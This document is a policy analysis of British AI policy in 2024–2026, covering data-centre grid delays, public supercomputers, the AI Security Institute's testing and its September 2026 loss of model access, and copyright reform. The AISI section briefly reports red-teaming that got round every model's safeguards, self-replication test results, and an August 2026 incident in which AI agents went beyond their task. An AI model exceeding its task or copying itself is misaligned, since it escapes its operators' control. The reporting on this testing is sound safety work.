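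Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also cutting back ambitious spending plans before selling shares to the public. This probably explains the timing of the pause better than the reasons OpenAI gave, because British electricity was already expensive when it announced the project seven months earlier, and the argument over copyright had already held up a bill in Parliament. Those reasons may still explain why OpenAI cut a British project, since a company that needs to save money will naturally look first at the places where building costs most.

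The plan was also less advanced than the announcement implied. OpenAI apparently never visited one of the key sites before announcing the project, according to a Guardian investigation described in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026). This alone proves little, because a company that intends to rent computing power can leave construction to the company it rents from. But OpenAI also never attached a sum of money to its plan. The pause therefore did not reduce the £31 billion total, which shows that the total is a poor measure of progress.

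### Waiting for the grid

Microsoft withdrew from a planned supercomputer site in Loughton, Essex, which Nscale was to build and own, with Microsoft as its main customer. The supercomputer was to have 23,040 Nvidia chips, draw 50 megawatts at first and possibly 90 later, and start running in early 2027. Microsoft was still promising it in June 2026, although an earlier investigation cited by Stan had found a scaffolding yard on the site and no sign of construction.

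In early October, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the grid could not supply enough power for Nscale's data centre site in Loughton. Microsoft left the project about two weeks later. Grid officials had told Nscale that they did not expect to connect the site until the 2030s, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026). Microsoft stressed that its decision concerned one site, and Nscale blamed a problem affecting the whole of London. Nscale remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power, but *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) noted that it had lost the site's only publicly announced customer.

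A data centre can wait years for electricity because of the way a connection works:

1. The developer asks the local network company, or the national transmission operator if the site is very large, for a connection of a certain size.
2. Engineers calculate whether the nearby substations, and the high-voltage lines that feed them, can carry the extra load.
3. If they can't, the network company offers a date that depends on new equipment and on the other projects already in the queue.
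4. The network company builds the equipment, which may need planning permission of its own, and finally switches on the supply.

Developers can often put up a building faster than the network company can finish the last two steps of connecting it to the grid. They also apply for connections at several places before deciding where to build, which lengthens the queue. The delay is a particular problem for AI because chips age quickly. If Nscale had installed its chips at Loughton in 2027 and waited until 2031 for power, it would have switched on a supercomputer several generations out of date.

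Developers can try to avoid the queue by generating power on site or by building where the grid has room. The growth zones take the second approach. Ministers chose places near large sources of power and set up a unit to arrange electricity, planning permission and customers for the first zones. The policy is sensible, and Loughton, which is close to London and outside the five zones, is a fair example of the problem it is meant to solve. The doubts about the Scottish scheme suggest that a remote site with plenty of land can also have trouble getting power.

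### Electricity prices and planning

Industrial users in the UK pay about three times the American price for electricity, which is a separate problem from access. A data centre that draws 50 megawatts all year uses 438,000 megawatt-hours, so each extra £10 per megawatt-hour adds about £4.4 million to its annual bill. A price gap of £100 per megawatt-hour between two countries, a figure chosen only for illustration, would add about £44 million a year at the more expensive site. That is a large sum, but 23,000 advanced chips probably cost hundreds of millions of pounds. An owner may therefore accept expensive power if it comes soon, because cheap power in the 2030s would come too late for chips bought in 2026.

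Ministers have offered electricity discounts only to growth zones in Scotland and north-east England, because those areas have more power than the grid can easily carry south. The discounts help sites there but not those near London, where many customers want their data centres.

Planning permission normally comes from the local council, and residents can object. In September 2026 people in Slough were protesting against a data centre that Microsoft planned to build there, according to Windows Central's *Data centres have become integral to our lives*. Growth zones are supposed to speed up decisions, but the early evidence is discouraging. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports that the council in South Oxfordshire, which contains the first zone at Culham, granted five relevant permissions in 2024 and one in 2025. These numbers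 are too small to prove the policy has failed, since one large scheme can matter more than five small ones. Developers may also need more than a year to prepare an application.

Britain has jurisdiction over planning, whoever owns the company. Ministers have mostly helped builders, with quicker decisions and cheaper electricity, and they did not change course after the setbacks of 2026. In November the growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" and expected construction to continue, according to *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026).

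Stargate UK and the Loughton supercomputer both depend on Nscale, which has financial risks of its own. In September it applied to sell shares in the US, and Patrizio reported that Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for about 85% of its contracts.

### Public supercomputers and the Sovereign AI Fund

The government has more control over the computers it pays for itself, though it has been inconsistent about them. In 2024 Labour cancelled £1.3 billion of projects, including £800 million for a computer at the University of Edinburgh. Ministers revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with £750 million, but the change of mind delayed researchers by most of a year.

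The computing capacity of the AI Research Resource grew from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025 (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Most of the increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that Sunak's government had commissioned and Labour switched on in July 2025. The target for 2030 is 420 exaflops, twenty times the 2025 level. Ministers committed £2 billion to the expansion and planned to make the supercomputing capacity at Cambridge six times larger by spring 2026.

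Ministers also set up a Sovereign AI Unit, chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. Its early projects were small and scientific. It gave £8 million to OpenBind, which is creating data for drug discovery, and computing time to Cambridge researchers who model materials. The full £500 million, to be spent over several years, equals about 11% of what private investors put into British AI companies in 2025 alone. It could help a few young companies substantially, but would not pay for the national champion at the frontier of AI that Clifford had proposed.

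In June 2026 Kendall announced an AI Hardware Plan worth £1.1 billion. *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026) listed £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, due by 2030, and £400 million for advanced chips. The government would spend £150 million of the chip money that summer on chips for running trained models. The idea is that British chip designers will find private customers more easily once they have a public one. Britain is already strong in chip design, through Arm and other companies.

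It is harder to say how much of the £1.1 billion was new. Ministers had already promised £750 million for Edinburgh, and it is unclear whether the £750 million in this plan was for a second machine or the same one. Koopman also described the £400 million for chips as part of the £750 million. If that is right, the two largest items overlap, and the rest of the £1.1 billion must be for other things, such as training engineers.

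*'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in September a group of technology executives called for far more investment, over £20 billion in five years, for computing, data centres, energy and government purchases of AI. They warned that countries without their own capacity would depend on decisions made elsewhere. They also wanted a plan from ministers within 90 days and protection against relying on a single AI model for critical services.

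The warning about dependence is reasonable, because one decision by Microsoft left the country's most prominent supercomputer project, at Loughton, without a customer. But the signatories would probably compete for the contracts. They included people from BT and from Cosine, the British AI laboratory that organised the letter, as well as from HPE, Leonardo and Sopra Steria, whose parent companies are American, Italian and French. £20 billion would not have brought Loughton electricity sooner unless much of it was spent on the grid.

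### What draws companies to Britain

Companies usually explain why they are investing at joint announcements with ministers, so they have a motive to be polite. The statements from September 2025 are still useful because each executive could choose what to praise. Jensen Huang of Nvidia praised Britain's combination of talent, research and industry, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce also mentioned talent. Sam Altman of OpenAI cited researchers, millions of ChatGPT users and a government that had been quick to see AI's potential. CoreWeave's chief executive referred to "responsible AI leadership", the closest any of them came to mentioning safety. None mentioned AISI, although it would have been easy to praise a British institution.

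Microsoft gave the most specific explanation, attributing its ability to invest so much "in no small measure" to the government's work on planning, electricity and a "more stable and open regulatory environment". It also argued that businesses need predictable rules and that the public needs confidence in how companies develop AI. This partly supports the idea that regulation affects investment, but it doesn't show that companies want no rules. A clear law could be more predictable than a bill that ministers kept promising and postponing.

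Competition regulation had damaged Britain's relations with Microsoft more than any AI safety rules had. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that relations had improved greatly since the "dark days" when the competition regulator opposed Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The regulator approved a revised deal in October 2023, and Microsoft announced its £2.5 billion investment in British data centres the following month. The end of that dispute explains the timing at least as well as the Bletchley summit does.

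OpenAI treated research and data centres differently in the UK. When it paused Stargate UK, it described London as its largest research hub outside the US, according to TechRound, citing Reuters. Researchers need colleagues, universities and visas, and London has long supplied the first two well. A data centre needs cheap power and a quick grid connection, which Britain mostly lacks. Microsoft has also expanded its London AI research team while giving up on Loughton.

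AISI may help a little with talent. It has more than 100 technical staff, including some who used to work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is good evidence that it can recruit from these companies. But this doesn't show that the companies came to London because of AISI, and DeepMind was there long before it.

A comparison with Finland also suggests that power matters more than safety rules in deciding where data centres go. In September 2026 Google announced €13 billion of investment in digital and energy infrastructure there (Kelly, 2026, *Google announces €13 billion infrastructure build-out in burgeoning European data center hub*). That is more than twice its British pledge, in a much smaller country that applies the EU's AI Act. If a demanding AI law drove data centres away, Finland should have struggled to attract this investment, though one case can't settle the matter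 and the two pledges cover different things.

The EU's main duties on AI developers apply when they offer a model in the EU, wherever the servers are, so a company cannot escape them by building in another country. A British testing law tied to sales in Britain would work in the same way. But the copyright law that applies to copying a book for training depends largely on where the copying takes place, so a developer can avoid British copyright rules by training its models abroad. Ministers who worry about losing data centres therefore have more reason to fear a strict copyright law than a law on safety testing.

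## 2024 to 2026: what AISI tests and what voluntary access allows

AISI costs far less than the public supercomputers, yet Britain's claim to lead in testing depends mostly on it. The institute's budget was £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year. In October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations". This was a 9% cut in cash terms, and a larger one after inflation, while the models AISI had to test were improving quickly. The same plan gave more than twice as much to the National Measurement System, which maintains standards for quantities such as time and mass. Ministers allocated more money to AISI in late 2026.

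Most of AISI's work needs technical specialists. It had more than 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and DSIT (2026) counted over 100 technical staff two years later. AISI says on its website that these staff have priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, and that it has over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Its leaders have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

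### How a test works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model could help someone attack a computer system or make a chemical or biological weapon. It also tests whether a model could act alone in ways its operators could not control, and how well the model's safeguards prevent misuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI's first public overview of its results, lists six methods.

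| Method | What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically marked tasks | Set questions or small hacking puzzles, which software marks | How much the model knows, and its basic skills |
| Long tasks | Ask for something like a full plan for a laboratory experiment | Whether it can apply its knowledge |
| Agent tasks | Give it tools and a goal in a simulated setting, such as a computer network | Whether it can complete many steps by itself |
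| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists try to get round its safeguards | How much effort misuse would take |
| Human uplift studies | Measure how much better people do a task with its help | Whether it is useful in practice |
| Human-impact studies | Run trials on users, for example on emotional dependence | How it affects people |

Pre-release testing begins when a developer agrees to give AISI an unreleased model, on terms the developer sets. Testers normally run each task ten times, because a model may solve a problem once and fail the next time. They compare the scores with those of earlier models and human experts. Specialists also try to break the model's safeguards. AISI then tells the developer what it found, so that weaknesses can be fixed before release, and informs other parts of government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports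 that such tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

The developer still decides whether to release the model. AISI cannot stop or delay the release, and no Act gives AISI the right to publish its results if the developer objects.

The public saw little of this work for two years. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that until December 2025 AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The overview it then published drew on tests of more than 30 models, but deliberately avoided comparing named models or developers and withheld details of the most sensitive tasks. Withholding those details is easy to defend because they could help attackers. The case for leaving out developers' names is weaker, since an MP who reads that some safeguards are much worse than others cannot find out whose they are.

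### Findings from 2025 and 2026

AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By late 2025, they completed half on average, and AISI had tested the first model able to do expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years' experience.

The testers also measured the longest cyber tasks that models could complete in half of their attempts, based on experts' estimates of how long a human specialist would take. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, and AISI estimated that it was doubling at least every eight months. The rate depends on the experts' estimates, and a test exercise is simpler than a real, defended network. But these errors would have to be very large to account for such a steep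 rise.

For biology and chemistry, AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design. People with doctorates scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, models scored about 40% below these experts in 2022 and up to 60% above them by 2025. Because the 60% is relative to the experts' 38%, the best model scored about 61% and still got roughly two in five questions wrong.

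Models were also up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This is more worrying than good exam results, because practical difficulties are among the obstacles that stop amateurs. However, 2025 models struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

AISI tested models' autonomy with software tasks that would take a human expert more than an hour. Models completed fewer than 5% of these tasks in late 2023 and 42% in mid-2025. In simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to do this unprompted. Newer models have since gone well beyond these results.

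AISI's findings on safeguards are probably the most useful to legislators, because developers can improve safeguards without making a model less capable. The testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, but of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other for certain kinds of harmful request. Developers can therefore make misuse much harder, even if they cannot rule it out, and legislators could reasonably expect those with weaker safeguards to catch up.

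In 2026 AISI compared the cyber skills of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a new closed model is good at attacking computer systems, defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards.

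Testing such models carries its own risks. In August 2026, AISI reported an incident in which AI agents went beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing by 1 October with tighter security, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Which companies give access

Progress was slow after the Bletchley summit, and most developers had still not provided AISI with a model by April 2024. Relations improved later that year, and AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. By 2026 AISI had access agreements with what DSIT called the major frontier developers.

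| Developer | What AISI could test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models before release, including the first Mythos models in 2026 | Withheld Mythos 5.1 in September; free to share again from October |
| OpenAI | Its models before release | The White House asked it to hold back new models in September; free to share again from October |
| Google DeepMind | Unreleased models, alongside joint research | Access restored in October |
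| Makers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek | Anything they publish | AISI needs no permission |

AISI also says that some companies let it see how they develop their models, which helps it advise them on safety. It might be hard to secure this access by law, because Parliament can order a company to submit a model more easily than it can order the company's engineers to speak freely about work in progress.

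### American controls on releases

Until 2026, developers decided what AISI could see. That year the American government began making part of that decision. In May it reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

In June the Commerce Department placed an export control order on Anthropic, which withdrew its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. American officials then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. A source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit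 its next model release* said that the officials and OpenAI considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not want this arrangement in the long term, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The order on Anthropic reportedly barred it from releasing the models to any foreign national. Read literally, that would include British officials, even those who test models for a close ally. The order probably had little practical effect on AISI, because AISI seems to have tested both models already. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) described AISI's exclusion in September as the first, which suggests that it had taken part in the tests before every earlier Anthropic release.

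The June restrictions mattered more as a precedent, because AISI's agreements are with companies and cannot override an order from the companies' own government. By July, American officials were also approving the lists of partners given early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called this system voluntary, but people familiar with it told the broadcaster CNBC that it was not.

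### AISI loses access in September 2026

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the models launched that week.

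Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to secure American computer systems before sharing the models with allies. A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, as quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The claim about past policy is hard to believe, because AISI had received the first Mythos models early and its exclusion would not have been news if it were routine.

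On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited that report and credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, since Kelly had reported the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 on 9 September, more than a month before the reversal.

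Developers may now share models with AISI without offending the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). They are not required to do so, and the White House could repeat its earlier request.

A delay of a few weeks in AISI's access to a model can do harm. Suppose a new model is good at finding flaws in software that British hospitals use. If AISI has the model a month before release, the National Cyber Security Centre can warn the hospitals and they can repair the flaws. If AISI has to wait until the day of release, attackers can start looking for the flaws at the same time. The White House used the same reasoning for American systems.

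A British law would almost certainly not have prevented the loss for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer that model in Britain and a law tied to British sales would not have applied. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were public launches, and Parliament could have made a test by AISI a condition of selling them in Britain. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have had to choose between obeying British law and following a request from their own government, and would probably have postponed the British launch until Washington relented. Ministers would have gained bargaining power, but British customers would have had to wait for new models.

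### Access as a national asset

Cavanaugh and Singer argued in July that privileged access helps both national security and growth. In their view, Britain's testing expertise and specialised companies give it something to offer the US and China in return for the most advanced AI. AISI's expertise did not stop the White House from cutting it off in September, which counts against part of this argument, although it may have helped Narayan get the decision reversed. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned that AISI could no longer take its access for granted and had to find other ways to be useful.

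They also suggest that AISI support Britain's AI assurance industry. They say companies and think tanks have grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit, creating 12,500 jobs and adding over £1 billion a year to the economy. The jobs figure comes from *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, a government report published in November 2024, when AISI was only a year old and too young to have created most of an industry that size. Companies were already paying for checks on data protection, bias and security, which have little to do with frontier models. AISI may have had more influence on specialists in advanced AI, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour.

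The government thinks that the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year with the right policies. It has set up an £11 million fund for new assurance technology, which is small beside that ambition. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose three further steps:

- AISI would develop Inspect, its free software for testing models, into a standard tool for the industry. Several other national institutes already use it, and new firms would save the cost of building their own.
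- AISI would help to set requirements for testing AI in critical services, where the government may want a British firm to do the work.
- The UK Accreditation Service, which approves testing and certification bodies, would certify firms that meet those requirements.

These steps would help Britain as a hub even if AISI lost early access again, because a bank or a power company needs someone to check the AI it has already bought. They would also make AISI partly responsible for promoting an industry, which it has not been since ministers separated safety testing from building national capability in 2023. A body that sets the standard, supplies the software and wants British firms to win contracts might be slow to admit that those firms' tests are poor. AISI also has few staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching them.

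### AISI's independence and the case for legal powers

AISI depends partly on ministers, whose interests differ from those of a neutral tester. Labour did not carry out its plan to put AISI at arm's length from government, so AISI stayed inside the department that was also courting AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister on AI. These ties help AISI's findings reach the top of government quickly, but they make it difficult for AISI to disagree openly with ministers.

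The other group is the developers, whom AISI has a reason not to embarrass even if nobody makes a threat. Publishing results without names is consistent with this, though AISI may simply have wanted to describe general trends. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A former official can say this more easily than one who still needs access to the same companies' next model.

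Reliance on goodwill may also discourage regulation. Ministers who fear losing access have a reason not to propose a law that developers dislike, and each successful test lets them say that the voluntary system works. AISI has been careful not to look like a regulator. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published the day after the White House's reversal became known, describes how AISI will help industry improve its practices and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". PoliticsHome later described AISI as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder (Taylor, 2026, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*).

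People who prefer the voluntary system reply that AISI could lose the cooperation that makes it useful if it gained legal powers. It might also lose staff if their work shifted to checking compliance with a statute. AISI pays specialists less than private companies do, and many of them presumably come for the research and the early look at new models.

Legal compulsion could damage cooperation, but American experience suggests that the risk is smaller than this reply implies. The US government used legal force against Anthropic in June, and in September the company was still working with American officials and following their wishes about whom to supply. The comparison is imperfect because Britain has much less power over an American company, and a British law might cause more resentment and secure less compliance. Parliament could reduce the danger to AISI by keeping it as a research body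 and giving the legal powers to another body. MPs had proposed a regulator by the end of 2026.

A right to test models just before release would also leave a gap. AISI warned in its October paper that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. A company may use a powerful system internally for months before it plans to sell it, and a law tied to the release date would not require anyone to examine the system during that time. To cover that period, Parliament would need powers over development, but most frontier development happens outside British jurisdiction.

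## January to September 2026: copyright, a shelved safety law and a new government

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth international AI summit in the series Britain began at Bletchley Park. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, led the British delegation. They went to promote growth, jobs, better public services and investment, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026). That announcement mentioned safety as a goal only once, in Lammy's reference to "robust and fair safety standards". The delegation also brought aid projects, including one to make AI work in 40 African languages and another to give African researchers computing power through the University of Cape Town.

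In the same announcement, ministers said they had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment in British AI since taking office. A month earlier they had put the previous year's total at £68 billion. The £68 billion figure counted pledges, so the £100 billion figure probably does too.

The declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers access to computing, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. *AI Summitry*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. On security, governments agreed that better understanding was important and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". The drafters also renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons", according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* (2026).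 It seems to have become the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practice.

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries initially backed the summit's declaration. The number later grew to 90, including Britain, the US, China, Russia and Iran. The declaration probably requires little of them, since so many governments were able to accept it.

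Britain's support for the Delhi text is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. It objected then that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't adequately address national security, and the Delhi text is no stronger on either. The US also refused to sign in Paris and then endorsed the Delhi text. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggested that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. The matching decisions make it more likely that American views influenced Britain in Paris, but they don't prove it. Britain also wanted business from India, whose companies had announced £1.3 billion of investment in the UK the previous October.

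India had good reasons to change the summit's focus, since most countries will use frontier models without building any. But Britain had lost its influence over the agenda of the summit series it had founded. Britain's safety work now continued mainly through AISI and the international scientific report.

### Sovereign AI before safety

The government's priorities at home had also changed. In early March, Hersey (2026) reported in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that ministers now put sovereign AI first, meaning AI companies, chips and computing that Britain controls or can rely on without foreign consent. The AI minister said AISI did not need more statutory powers and the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong.

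The concern about sovereignty was well founded. In July the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to technology, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Two months later the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI. But ministers could have pursued both sovereignty and testing powers, because a law on testing would mainly have required parliamentary time rather than the billions needed for chips and data centres.

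The promise to regulate quickly is less convincing. Parliament can pass an emergency Act in days, as it did in March 2020 at the start of the Covid pandemic, but to write a good one, officials need to have settled which models it covers, who tests them and what happens if a model fails. Labour had promised a law on frontier models in July 2024 but had still not published a consultation on those questions. A fast law would also come too late for some harms, because Parliament cannot recall copies of a dangerous model that a developer has already released for anyone to download.

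### Two attempts to relax copyright law

Ministers had spent years trying to change copyright law to benefit AI developers. Training a large model involves copying billions of texts, images or recordings so that software can find patterns in them, which lawyers call text and data mining. British law has allowed this without the copyright owner's permission since 2014, but only for non-commercial research.

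In June 2022, Boris Johnson's government announced that it would extend this exception to every purpose, including commercial AI. Copyright owners could have charged for access to their work but not refused permission for mining. Musicians, publishers and picture agencies objected strongly, and a House of Lords committee called the plan misguided. Ministers dropped it in February 2023. Officials then asked AI companies and copyright owners to agree a voluntary code, but the two sides could not agree, and officials gave up a year later.

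Labour tried again with a consultation that opened in December 2024 and set out four options, numbered 0 to 3. The effects in this table come from the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the assessment that ministers published that March.

| Option | Rule | Likely benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Developers who copy works in Britain usually need permission | The market for licences keeps growing | The law goes on discouraging the training of general-purpose models in Britain |
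| 1. Stronger copyright | Developers always need a licence, even for models they train abroad and sell in Britain | Creators may earn more | Foreign developers may delay their products or leave the market |
| 2. Broad exception | Developers can copy works they have lawful access to, without permission | AI companies gain most | Creative businesses may invest less |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out | As option 2, unless the owner has reserved the rights | Both sides may gain something | The result depends on how many owners opt out, and how easily |

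Ministers preferred option 3, which resembled EU law. Under that option, a photographer could put a machine-readable notice on her website, and software that collects training data would have to exclude her pictures. But a newspaper or a fan may have posted the same pictures elsewhere without the notice. Many creators said they could never track down every copy, and that individuals and small firms would be least able to do so.

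AI companies, by contrast, worried that the exception would be of little use if the owners of the most valuable works all opted out. OpenAI feared having to check before each new training run whether more owners had reserved their rights. Several developers of general-purpose models therefore opposed the compromise that ministers had designed partly for them, and asked for option 2. The trade body techUK said some of its members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive.

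The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 3% of the 11,520 responses supported option 3. Many people sent template letters, so the percentages measure how well each side organised rather than public opinion. They were still a serious warning to ministers, because few respondents supported the plan even among those it was meant to help.

### The fight over the data bill

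While the consultation was open, opponents used a government data bill already before Parliament to press their case sooner. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would require AI developers to disclose which copyright works they had used. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the musicians who campaigned against the government's plans.

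Kidron argued that an author who does not know that a developer has copied her book cannot ask for payment or go to court. Ministers agreed that transparency mattered but did not want to legislate on one part of the dispute before they had settled the rest. The Lords and Commons sent the transparency measure back and forth in May 2025.

The Lords gave way in June 2025. In exchange, ministers accepted a legal duty to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). Copyright owners did not get the disclosure rule, but they had shown ministers that any bill to relax copyright would face a long fight in the Lords.

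### Getty Images v Stability AI

The courts might have settled what the existing law meant. Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued the London company Stability AI, alleging among other things that it had copied Getty's pictures to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

By the trial in 2025, however, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training in Britain and dropped that part of its case (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The High Court therefore never ruled on whether a company may train a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed works.

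Getty also argued that supplying the finished model in Britain was unlawful. British law restricts the import and sale of "infringing copies", such as pirated discs, including those made abroad. On 4 November 2025 the court held that an AI model could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of somebody's work. A trained model consists of numerical weights, which each training image adjusts very slightly. The judge found no evidence that Stable Diffusion stored any of Getty's pictures, so Getty lost on this point. It won only a narrow argument about its trade marks.

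Under this reasoning, another claimant might still win in Britain by proving that a model had memorised their work. Models sometimes memorise a work that appears many times in their training data. A court in Munich found that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics, because it could reproduce them. Getty's case was under appeal in March 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected any hearing to be many months away.

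### What developers can and cannot do

If a company downloads a million recent novels in Manchester to train a chatbot, without paying for them, it makes a million copies under British law. This infringes copyright unless an exception applies, and the authors could sue. The research exception would not cover a commercial company, and the exception for temporary copies has strict conditions.

If the company downloads the same novels in Texas, American law applies, because copyright depends on where the copying takes place. The company can argue that its copying is "fair use". American courts had not yet settled how far this defence covers AI training, and most of the 70 or more copyright cases begun there reportedly involved it. On the High Court's reasoning, the company can then lawfully offer the trained chatbot to customers in Manchester, as long as the model does not contain the novels.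 If the chatbot reproduces a whole chapter for a British user, the author may have a claim over that output.

Britain is therefore strict about training in the UK but fairly open to models trained elsewhere. Large developers told the government they train their general-purpose models abroad, usually in the US. Smaller British companies more often adapt an existing model with specialist material, such as medical records or case law, and are less able to move that work overseas.

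### The 2026 report

The government published its report and economic assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. Ministers announced that an exception with an opt-out was no longer their preferred policy, and did not choose another. They said they would gather more evidence, watch foreign courts and help industry agree good practice on disclosure. In *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, Fairhurst (2026) wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options".

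The UK government acknowledged that it was uncertain how much AI investment a change in copyright law would bring, or how much Britain would benefit from it. Energy prices, computing power and support for small companies also influence where developers train their models. If American courts accept the fair use defence, a British exception might not move much training to Britain, because developers could continue training in the United States. Ministers had twice proposed to weaken the rights of a large industry without good evidence that AI companies would respond by investing or training more in Britain.

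In the economic assessment, officials valued the creative industries at £146 billion a year and the AI sector at about £12 billion. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because £62 billion of the first figure comes from software and computer services, which include many AI companies. That still leaves £84 billion for film, advertising, publishing, music and the rest. Officials also cited an estimate that using AI across the economy could add £55–140 billion a year by 2030. But British businesses can adopt AI trained abroad, so most of that gain probably does not depend on a copyright exception.

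OpenAI paused Stargate UK three weeks after the report came out, and some journalists linked the decision to copyright. Copyright would have been an odd reason, because the project was meant to run models and the dispute was mainly about training them. Copyright can still affect a running model, for example when it downloads articles to answer a question.

### Who gained from the stalemate

Copyright owners gained the most in the political argument. They stopped a plan that two governments had backed and kept the right to demand a licence for AI training in Britain. Some were making money from licences. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the consultation that 39% of its members had sold licences to AI companies or were discussing doing so.

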